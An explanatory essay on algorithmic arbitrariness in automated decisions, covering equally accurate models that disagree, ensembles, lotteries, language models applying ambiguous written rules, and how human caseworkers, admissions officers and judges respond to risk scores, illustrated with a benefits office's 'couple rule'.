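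The average of 91% understates the problem. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people, but for the others, more than 500 people, at least one equally good model gave the opposite answer. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo had also required that signs of rehabilitation never raise a person's score, which narrowed the range of alternative models. A wider search might have found models that changed the answer for some of the people on whom all 78 agreed.

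### Averaging and abstaining

The office could average the models' scores and apply its threshold to the result. This makes the answer depend less on any one seed. But two small groups of models can still give different averages, and Singh and Castillo object that a combined model is harder to interpret. A claimant whose score is the average of ten formulas would find it harder to work out which facts counted against her.

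The office can instead abstain when the models disagree and send those claims to a person. Suppose it trains five models that each make 130 errors. All five agree on 850 claims and are wrong about 80 of them, while each is wrong about 50 of the remaining 150. If the office uses the models to decide only the claims they agree on, it covers 85% of claims and decides 90.6% of those correctly. Reviewers see the 150 contested claims, but none of the 80 on which every model made the same mistake.

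Lockfisch and colleagues tested this rule with groups of two, five and ten models. In most cases, accuracy and stability rose while coverage fell, but stability got worse in two of the ultrasound pools. On the chest X-rays, some errors remained because all the models made them, so unanimity is weak evidence that an answer is right.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a finer trigger than a vote. For a case x, their consistency score is

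c = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(v)|

Here f̄(x) is the models' average score, fₖ is model k's score, and v is a slightly altered copy of the case. The second term averages over all the models and many such copies. If three models score a household 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the average is 0.70, which is 0.20 from the midpoint. If small alterations shift the scores by 0.05, c is 0.15. If they shift them by 0.18, c is only 0.02, and a reviewer should probably look at the claim even though all three models gave the same answer.

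Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. They trained 100 versions of a language model with different seeds, all with error rates within three percentage points of the best version's. About 40% of the errors went unreviewed with a single model, compared with 25% with three models and 15% with all 100. Ten models were enough for most of the improvement. The researchers chose the threshold so that at most about 32% of cases would go to review when they used all 100 models. They also assumed that reviewers always give the right answer, an assumption the benefits office can't make.

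### Choosing a model for other reasons

If several models are equally accurate, the office can choose among them on other grounds. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) credits Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), among others, with treating multiplicity as an opportunity to find better trade-offs. Suppose one model makes 90 wrongful cuts and 40 wrongful payments, while another makes 60 wrongful cuts and 70 wrongful payments. Choosing the second spares 30 households a wrongful cut with no loss of accuracy. But the office then has to defend a preference that people can dispute, which it could avoid by claiming that the data determined the choice.

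Singh and Castillo searched for the model with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, allowing a loss of one percentage point on the training objective. Among people released in 2019, the largest gap was about 5 points. An outside audit had recommended a more complex model, which had a gap of 11 points in false alarms. Their ordinary scoring models already had average gaps of 6 points or less, so the search added little on the new cases.

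They also tested a rule that gives each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. They base it on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and describe it as a built-in appeal because people get what they would have won by objecting successfully. The table compares it with single scoring models fitted without the fairness search, averaged over ten seeds.

| Decision rule | Accuracy | Rated high-risk among those who did not return to prison | Rated low-risk among those who did |
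|---|---|---|---|
| A single model | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| The lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The lenient rule raised accuracy partly because the models overestimated risk. For recent years, the training data included people who had returned to prison but not those who had stayed out, because researchers must wait five years to confirm that someone has not returned. About 55% of the training cases were people who returned, compared with 29% of the test cases. The rule corrects for this imbalance, so it might not raise accuracy where the data are balanced. Adding models to the pool can only make the rule more lenient, so whoever decides when to stop adding them also decides how lenient it is.

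### The same refusal everywhere

All these methods give the office one rule to use for everyone. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision in hiring or lending usually doesn't wrong the person it misjudges. They say an arbitrary screening tool is one that serves the lender's own aims badly, and a refused applicant has no right to have the lender pursue its profits efficiently. She does have a complaint if the lender discriminates by race or breaks a promise about its criteria, but then the wrong is the discrimination or the broken promise rather than the arbitrariness.

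Creel and Hellman's conclusion changes when many companies use the same tool. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the same 10,000 qualified applicants. If they use one model, all three refuse the same 1,000 people. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only about 10 people. Each lender is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference would not show up in any lender's accuracy figures. Creel and Hellman argue that being shut out of a whole sector is a serious harm that needs a justification, and that there is none when the tool is arbitrary. Even if a tool works well for each company, that may not be enough to justify so much exclusion.

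Breaking up a dominant supplier may not be enough. Creel and Hellman note that competing image classifiers trained on the same public collection of photographs make many of the same mistakes, and lenders that train models on similar credit records could have the same problem. It would also not be enough for each lender to choose a different model from the Rashomon set, because the equally accurate models in the Catalan study mostly made the same errors.

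The first half of their argument doesn't apply to the benefits office. A lender can largely choose its own criteria, but a statute sets the criterion for the couple rule, and a claimant is entitled to a decision under it. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest that patients have a similar right to consistent, evidence-based treatment. The second half applies more strongly, since a household that the office misjudges has no other office to try.

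### Lotteries for scarce places

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose lotteries as a remedy in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They start from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that she get it. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and their chances of survival with it are 51% and 49%. Always choosing the first gives the second no chance, although her claim is almost as strong. Broome's solution is a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims, which gives both patients a real chance.

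The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery goes wrong when claims are very unequal. If the survival chances are 99% and 1%, it would be very unfair for the second patient to win. The expected loss doesn't explain why this case seems so much worse, because the weighted lottery lowers the average chance of survival by about one percentage point in both cases. The objection is about what the patient with the far stronger claim is owed.

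Jain and colleagues accept the objection and limit the lottery. In one version, half the places go to the people with the strongest claims, and the rest are allocated by a weighted draw among the next strongest. They simulated several organisations that each had places for a quarter of the applicants. With more than two organisations, a lottery that lowered expected success by about 2 percentage points reduced the share of people refused everywhere by more than a fifth.

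They also used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate who should get help finding a job. Without a lottery, the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk received help, and 63.3% of them did stay unemployed for at least a year. Drawing lots for half the places lowered this figure by 0.8 percentage points.

A lottery based on disagreement between models lowered the success rate less. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. They then drew lots among the people whom only some models ranked that high, with better odds for those chosen by more models. For one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lot and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%.

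This argument applies when there are too few places for everyone with a good claim. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant separately, not in competition with others. The couple rule is similar to criminal justice in this respect. Paying one household the single rate doesn't use up a place that another household needed, so the office can't justify drawing lots on grounds of scarcity.

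### What a lottery costs in accuracy

The accuracy lost by drawing an answer at random depends on the score p, assuming that p is calibrated. A threshold of 0.5 always picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), while a fair coin is right half the time. A draw that answers "couple" with probability p is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², because the draw and the label can both be "couple" or both be the other answer.

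| Score | Threshold | Fair coin | Draw weighted by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.905 |

In the office's 1,000 claims, flipping a coin for the 200 households at 0.55 adds about ten errors and lowers accuracy from 87% to 86%, just as reviewers who were right half the time would. A weighted draw for all 1,000 households would make about 175 errors, because it would also leave the clear claims partly to chance. Drawing lots only near the threshold therefore avoids most of the added errors.

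The coin also changes who bears the errors. The threshold wrongly cuts 90 of the borderline households, while the coin wrongly cuts about 45 and wrongly pays about 55. But an office that wants only to minimize the harm from errors never has a reason to toss the coin, so the case for it has to rest on fairness. Depending on how much worse the office considers a wrongful cut than a wrongful payment, it does at least as well by paying all 200 households the single rate or by cutting them all.

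Drawing a model at random for each household loses even less accuracy. If every model in the pool makes 130 errors, a random mixture of them also makes 130 on average. Households on which all the models agree always get the same decision. For the others, the probability of each decision equals the share of models that produce it. Singh and Castillo tested random selection on the Catalan data and found that the lowest-risk rule had higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on people who returned to prison and its accuracy on those who did not.

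### Whether a lottery gives reasons

A person who loses a lottery may object that nobody gave her a reason. Creel and Hellman reply that an organisation can have a reason for holding a lottery, such as believing it is the fairest way to allocate loans. She could then question whether a lottery was appropriate, who was allowed to enter, or how the organisation set the odds, but not why she lost and the next person won.

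This may be enough when places are scarce, because the honest explanation is that there were too few. It isn't enough under the couple rule, because a woman who says the rule was never meant for carers is making an argument about the law. A coin toss doesn't answer that argument, even if the result favours her.

Using a single model does not always avoid a lottery. If a different random seed would have reversed a person's result, the office using the model has in effect already held a lottery, without telling them or publishing the odds. *Systemizing Multiplicity* reserves "randomness" for deliberate, controlled chance, as distinct from uncontrolled arbitrariness. Jain and colleagues argue that leaving the variation to officials is not a good substitute, because social biases can concentrate inconsistent human decisions on marginalised groups. People may still dislike an open lottery, and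 Singh and Castillo cite research that found unfavourable attitudes towards randomisation.

The one scarce good the benefits office has to allocate is its reviewers' time. In the earlier example, where reviewers had time for only 100 of the 200 borderline claims, accuracy was highest, at 90.5%, when they heard only the claims with missing facts. If the office drew the 100 claims by lot, reviewers would hear about 50 of those and about 50 that depended on the disputed reading. They would make about 30 errors, the classifier would make 45 on the claims not drawn, and accuracy would be 88.5%. Measured accuracy would be two percentage points lower, but every borderline household would have an even chance of putting its argument to someone who can answer with reasons.

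## Language models that apply written rules

A reviewer can answer an argument about the couple rule because she can read the rule. A trained classifier has learned only from labels, but a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can take the rule itself as input. An operator supplies the text of the rule and the case, and the model generates a verdict. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes this change in hate-speech detection, where a written instruction can replace a large set of labelled posts. Employers can use the same method to rank applicants by how "qualified" they are, and teachers can use it to grade essays against a rubric.

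A language model that applies written rules would undo some of the losses that training causes for the benefits office. The office would no longer have to reduce a claimant's three-page explanation of why she still lives with her former partner to a row of ones and zeros. If a tribunal rules that sharing bills does not make flatmates a couple, the office can add that sentence to the instructions and apply it to every household the same day. With a trained classifier, reversing one label among 200 barely moved the score. The office still gets one verdict per household, and each verdict depends on some reading of "couple", even though ambiguity may seem to have returned now that the rule is in ordinary language again.

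### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that language models can remove ambiguity even when the rule is open. They define "ambiguity collapse" as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally argue about its meaning. The definition covers vague terms, but not words with one obviously correct sense in context. They also accept that a model must often pick one reading to be useful.

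Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an Iowa school district that had to comply in 2023 with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". The district used ChatGPT to screen books instead of having staff review each one. They point out that the Bible would be a borderline case, because some passages allude to sex. Staff reviewing it would have had to decide whether an allusion counts as a depiction. A yes or no from the model settles that question without anyone discussing it.

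Officials settle ambiguous terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models differ because they are cheap enough to run on a huge scale and because people tend to treat their confident prose as the final answer. A model's interpretation also lacks the identifiable authors and route of appeal that an institution's usually has.

They sort the risks into three levels. At the process level, the district's staff lose the chance to deliberate and, over time, the skill to do it. The power to decide what "depict" means also moves from accountable public officials to the company that built the model. At the output level, staff see a definite answer and do not learn that the book was borderline or that another reading was possible. People may then mistake the model's own standard of decency for the neutral meaning of the law.

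Ecosystem-level effects arise when many institutions do the same. If other districts copied the Iowa list, one early reading of "depict" could become the accepted one. If they all used the same few models, they might all remove the same borderline books, much as lenders sharing one model would all refuse the same applicants. Fixing a term's meaning can also break up a coalition that depended on its vagueness, such as legislators who voted for the same words because each group could read them its own way.

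Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate these risks but do not measure how often they occur. Some of the risks existed before language models, because a classifier trained on majority labels also hides the other readings. If the Iowa staff had checked the books themselves, they might also have applied a single reading without discussion.

### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) measured how far models differ when they apply the same written rule. The rules came from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The researchers reworded 56 of these principles as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five openly available models then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations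 complied with each rule.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Such disagreement occurred in 94% of conversations for a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, and in 86% for a rule that it must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but in only 21% for a rule about respecting freedom of thought and religion.

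He and colleagues also measured the size of each split by its entropy,

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

where P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split 4–1 and 0.97 when they split 3–2. The average for the equality rule was 0.81. Five people tossing coins would fail to agree 94% of the time and have an average entropy of 0.83, so on this rule the panel was hardly more unanimous than chance.

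The models were not necessarily answering at random. The conversations were a sample of everyday requests, and many probably had nothing to do with equality. A soup recipe does not "clearly recognize" any right, so it breaks the rule on a literal reading, but a judge who considers the rule's purpose would let it pass. He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies to a situation. Their rewording may have added to the problem, because the original principles were for choosing the better of two replies, while the new versions set a requirement for every reply. The judges had to answer without explaining their choices, so the results do not show which readings produced the splits.

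### Interpretive constraints and rule refinement

Courts limit this kind of variation with conventions about how to read statutes, twelve of which He and colleagues turned into instructions for the models. A "narrow" instruction is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words and ignore any wider purpose, while a "broad" one is to consider what the rule's designer would have wanted to achieve. Others are to assume, for example, that a list excludes whatever it leaves out, or that every word must add something. The researchers tested these interpretive constraints on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. The table shows average entropy.

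| The reply must... | No instruction | Best of the 12 instructions | Worst of the 12 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best instruction for each rule lowered entropy by a quarter to a third. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the best instruction was chosen after the results were known, and no instruction was best for every rule. Some instructions also created disagreement where the models had previously agreed. On the rule about humanity's benefit, eleven of the twelve instructions raised entropy in the average agreed case by more than they lowered it in the average disputed case.

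An instruction also changes which verdict prevails. Without one, all five models favoured broad readings on average, so omitting it is not neutral. In the benefits office, an instruction to ignore purpose would stop the woman who looks after her disabled cousin from arguing that the rule was never meant for carers.

The second remedy, rule refinement, changes the rule itself. He and colleagues had a small language model rewrite five rules, while a larger one judged each version under all twelve instructions. In the more successful method, they trained the small model with a reward for lowering entropy and staying close to the original wording. The best rewrites lowered average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. These results come from a single judge model, so they do not show that five different models would agree as closely.

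Rewriting can change what a rule requires. One rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the rewritten version required only that a reply "must not promote or condone" it, which removed the duty to speak against torture. Replies unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, clearly satisfy the new version, which probably explains much of the gain in agreement. Most of the seven people who checked this rewrite still saw no substantial change in meaning. They judged the other method more harshly. In that method, the small model proposed new wordings and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy. This turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement for at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme".

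### When the rule is a bare phrase

A platform that asks a model to remove "hate speech" without defining it leaves the model even more to decide. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven moderation systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and deliberately supplied no definition. Average scores for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for a moderation tool from Mistral. On hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's tool averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's averaged 0.42.

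The systems' scores differ more than their decisions do, because the systems use different thresholds. OpenAI's tool appeared to flag sentences that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's those above about 0.63. A sentence that scores 0.5 would therefore be removed under OpenAI's threshold but not under Mistral's.

The systems disagreed most clearly about sentences that praised a group but named it with a slur. When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences 0.86 or higher, while OpenAI's tool scored them 0.14 or lower. Either result is defensible, since a slur may degrade people whatever the rest of the sentence says, or a rule against hate may be about the sentence's message. A platform that buys one of these systems adopts one of these positions, perhaps unknowingly.

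The general-purpose models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may differ less. The study also has no human judgments to compare with the models' scores. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes are now making that comparison.

### Consistency or plurality

He and colleagues regard divergence mainly as inconsistency that developers should reduce, because a person's result should not depend on which model judges her. Law has precedents and appeals partly to keep results from depending on the judge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats disagreement as noise when it may reflect several defensible moral positions. They would worry even if every model agreed, because agreement would hide that anyone had made a choice.

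Some of the variation in models' verdicts is plainly noise. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that models sometimes reversed their verdict on whether a text was hateful, although larger models did so less. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that verdicts also shifted when researchers assigned a model a different personality type. A moderator's personality should not affect what counts as hate speech. For this kind of variation, He and colleagues are right that like cases should be treated alike.

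Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the disagreement over "humanity's benefit" as evidence of reasonable moral difference. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because much of the disagreement may come from applying the rule to conversations that have nothing to do with humanity's future. Their warning about agreement is stronger. Suppose the twelve instructions split 7–5 on whether the carer and her cousin "live as a couple", an entropy of 0.98. If an automatic rewriter replaced the phrase with "share a home and a bank account", entropy would fall to 0 and the carer would lose under every instruction, even though the legislature never voted for the new wording.

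A claimant can contest a model's interpretation of a rule only if the model applies that interpretation consistently. The office deciding the claim could test this by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the claimant's surname, and seeing whether the decision stays the same.

The two positions also conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues accept that ambiguity can reflect legitimate trade-offs, and that their method does not guarantee a rewrite will match the rulemaker's intent. The office could use disagreement to find where the rule is open to interpretation, have an accountable body choose a reading, and then apply it to everyone. The claimant would still need a way to reopen the choice if her case showed that the body had overlooked something.

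### Designs that keep several readings in view

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that systems show several interpretations side by side, with a short reason for each. For the carer, the output might be that the pair are a couple if the rule is about shared money, because they have a joint account, but not if it is about romance, because they are cousins and he cannot manage his own affairs. She could then see which argument she has to win. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research by Wright which found that models offer only a few generic accounts of terms like "democracy" and leave out rarer but reasonable ones. A list of interpretations might therefore omit the unusual one a claimant needs.

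A system can also check for disagreement without showing it to anyone outside the office. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a pipeline, presented by Dave Wilner, in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who write the policy, because the policy's wording may need work. Paraphrases might all share one reading, though, so the office would probably do better with instructions that require different readings. In exploratory tests, He and colleagues found that three or four of their twelve instructions captured most of the disagreement.

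Comparing a language model's answers under narrow and broad instructions might catch the carer's claim, which a trained classifier would score confidently and so not send to reviewers. A language model given her explanation could well answer "couple" under the narrow instruction and "not a couple" under the broad one, and that difference would flag her claim. The comparison would not help if her explanation were missing from the file, or if the model gave the same answer under both instructions.

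Comparing different models is another option, but it can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose each of five models departs from the usual reading in 10% of claims, independently of the others. At least one will do so in 41% of claims, so flagging every disagreement would send about 410 of 1,000 households' claims to a reviewer. Flagging only 3–2 splits would send about 80. That is more manageable, but it ignores cases where only one model differs, and that difference may be the only sign that the rule doesn't fit.

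Developers can also train models to ask for clarification when a request has several readings, and researchers have built test sets for this ability. Asking works well when the person who answers has the authority to choose a reading. A manager can say whether "qualified" means experienced or quick to learn. A benefits claimant can supply a missing fact, but neither she nor the clerk who typed the request can decide what "couple" means in the statute.

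That question must be decided by a body accountable for its choice, such as a tribunal, the legislature or an agency that makes rules in public. Its ruling can then go into the instructions. A definition does not always remove vagueness, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, so the office would need to keep referring new borderline cases to that body. More speculatively, they suggest having the model compare each case with decided examples and explain which it resembles more, as a common-law judge might.

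They offer these designs as principles and report no trials of how the designs affect accuracy or people's ability to challenge decisions. He and colleagues measured agreement, which differs from accuracy because five models can agree on a verdict that a court would overturn.

### Relying on a model's reasons

A claimant can respond to the loosely worded reasons that a language model generates, but those reasons may be unrelated to its verdict. In an American insurance dispute, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the model's answer was yes, with a tidy explanation, but that other prompts produced the opposite answer. A good justification is weak evidence that a verdict is right if the model can also justify the opposite verdict.

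*xList-Hate* notes that most explanations in hate-speech detection are still produced after the decision. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, argue that a model's reasoning remains opaque even when it reasons step by step before answering, and that nothing in the text separates verified steps from good guesses. They propose translating legal rules into a formal language that a separate program can check. For deadlines and tax calculations, the program could prove that the result follows from the rules as translated. For open-textured terms, it could confirm only that the argument covers every required step, and mark the points where someone might dispute a judgment. A claimant would then know that her case depended on how "couple" was interpreted, but the check would not establish whether that interpretation was correct.

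The office can test a stated reason more directly by running the claim again with one thing changed. If the letter gives the joint account as the reason, the office can delete the account from the file and see whether the verdict changes. An unchanged verdict does not prove that the stated reason was false, because the verdict may have had another sufficient ground. The office can also change the claimant's surname, which should make no difference.

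A claimant may not need to know what happened inside the model if the office adopts the letter's reasons as its own. She can then argue that the statute does not support them, or show that the office paid another household with the same facts. These challenges help her only if the office is bound by those reasons. Otherwise, it can respond to a successful objection by generating a new letter with a different reason for the same cut.

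## What human reviewers do with a score

The benefits office could have a caseworker, rather than a classifier or language model, make the final decision on every claim. She would also see the 800 clear claims that a deferral rule leaves to the machine, so she could hear from the carer whose score is 0.95. Whether this restores discretion depends on how she uses the machine's answer.

### Approving, overriding and weighing a score

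The caseworker has the final say in every case, but she exercises no discretion if the system drafts the letter and she approves it with a click, unread. If she disagrees with a draft, she can override it, perhaps after writing a reason and getting a supervisor's signature, but the machine's answer stands unless she acts. If the system drafts nothing, she weighs the score with the rest of the file, including her interview notes, and has to choose a reading of "couple" herself.

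How often people agree with a system doesn't show which of these they are doing. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that users of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, agree with it 96.8% of the time. They confirm or change its rating without first recording their own, so nobody can tell how often they would have chosen the same rating unaided. In the benefits office, a caseworker who never looked at the scores might still match the classifier on 95% of the 800 clear claims and half of the 200 borderline ones, an overall agreement rate of 86%.

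### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People show automation bias when they follow a machine's recommendation even though available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. A caseworker commits an error of commission if she cuts a payment because the score is high, although the file proves that the couple separated. She commits an error of omission if she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews checked less when automation was present and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. The clinicians whose accuracy fell from 62% to 50% when they saw wrong predictions showed the same bias.

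Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may stop using it, even when it is more accurate than they are. Both terms depend on someone being able to identify the right answer, which is a problem when the rule is disputed. If a caseworker rejects the score of 0.95 for the carer, the labels can't show whether she is irrationally distrustful of the classifier or using her discretion well.

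Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested monitoring on a task with known answers. Their 292 participants predicted American students' percentile ranks on a maths test from short profiles, with a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to accept the recommendation, and the other could adjust it. Participants who could adjust were less likely to change a recommendation when its error was larger, and they made smaller changes when they did.

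This happened whether the recommendation came from the model or from a person, so deference to machines can't be the whole explanation. The participants, mostly students in Switzerland, saw only the facts that the model used and received no feedback on their accuracy, which gave them little basis for spotting a bad recommendation. But they followed the model's recommendations more closely than almost identical ones from a person, which suggests automation bias.

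### An experiment in college admissions

Experts with a full file may behave differently. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests, and applications were rising. It used a model to predict each applicant's chance of admission and showed admissions officers the result as a score from 1 to 10, based on tenths of the applicant pool.

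The researchers built two models with the same method and variables, but trained one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. In a validation test, the first had an 86.9% chance of ranking a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a rejected one, and the second had an 87.8% chance. Yet the models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants in the experiment. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show, and officers didn't know which model it came from.

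Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical. Random assignment between two defensible models let the researchers compare higher and lower scores without using a model known to be inferior. They call the effect algorithmic sensitivity,

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)]

where Y is 1 for an admission and 0 for a rejection, H is the higher of the applicant's two scores and L is the lower. The average covers only applicants on whom the models disagreed. The measure doesn't require anyone to know whom the university should have admitted, so it could also be used for claims that depend on a disputed rule.

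Each applicant has only one real outcome, so the researchers compared groups. For example, among applicants who scored higher on the first model than on the second, they compared those whose officers saw the first score with those whose officers saw the second.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
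|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.29 |
| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 0.56 |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0.42 |

The overall effect has a standard error of 0.33 percentage points and a p-value of 0.21, so an estimate at least this far from zero would be unsurprising if the scores had no effect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the experiment can't exclude an effect that would matter to applicants. The upper end would mean about 11 more admissions per 1,000 of these applicants, on a base of 42.

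About 45% of the disagreements were by a single point on the ten-point scale, which an officer could reasonably ignore. If officers relied on the scores, larger gaps should have had larger effects in the same direction, but they didn't. Showing officers the second model's score was associated with more admissions when that score was four points higher, but with fewer when it was five points higher. The researchers also found no consistent effect among applicants with a better chance of admission, those who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

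Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. Officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them while treating modest differences as unimportant. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but this doesn't show that officers used it. The models had learned to predict the university's decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if officers never looked at the scores.

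The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus and never used it as a cut-off. Officers could also read recommendation letters, which the models did not use. Under these conditions, the officers' judgment seems to have kept most of the arbitrary differences between equally accurate models from affecting applicants. The experiment doesn't show whether two officers would have agreed about the same applicant, or what they would have decided without any score.

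### Catching wrong scores in child protection

Call workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk of a further report or of the child's removal from home. If the removal score is at least 18, the system labels the investigation mandatory, but a supervisor can approve a decision not to investigate.

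A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to see whether workers noticed. For 11,802 reports, they compared the score on the worker's screen with one recalculated later. Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others.

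The workers' suspicions were often justified. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families in that range whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The evidence that workers resisted wrong mandatory labels is weaker, because the county still investigated most of the families given those labels. Some of those investigations may have been warranted, since the recalculated score is only an estimate of risk.

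The workers heard the calls and could look up the families' records, which were correct even when the tool misread them. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped but couldn't test the effect of each one separately, and they ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

Workers' departures from the tool also affected racial disparities. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used corrected data to repeat an earlier study of the county. If the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1% respectively, a gap of 7.1 points. The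 gap had been 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so the workers mainly prevented the tool from widening it.

The correction reversed the study's result on accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the corrected data, the workers using the tool were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that the workers didn't accept the tool's definition of a correct decision, so its benchmarks measure their performance on a task they weren't trying to do.

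*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in child protection in which access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. A score can therefore reduce bias in human decisions as well as introduce it.

### When a score comes with a recommendation

The admissions score came without a recommended action for officers. Criminal courts often attach one to a score, and that seems to have a larger effect.

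Virginia introduced risk scores for nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s. The sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for offenders who scored below a cut-off. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off with otherwise similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative.

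Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, who had high scores because age strongly predicts reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points. Judges have traditionally considered young people less culpable, so these overrides served a purpose that the score left out. There was no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use it less over time.

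Kentucky is a clearer test of recommendations because judges there already saw risk scores. In June 2011 they also began receiving recommendations, but only for defendants below a cut-off. Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the change came from the recommendation, since the predictions had stayed the same. Albright suggests that judges worried less about making a mistake when they could point to a recommendation.

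Changing the score had no detectable effect in the admissions experiment, while adding a recommended action to an unchanged score had a large effect in Kentucky. The settings differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a caseworker may keep more discretion if she sees "0.55" than if she sees "couple: reduce payment".

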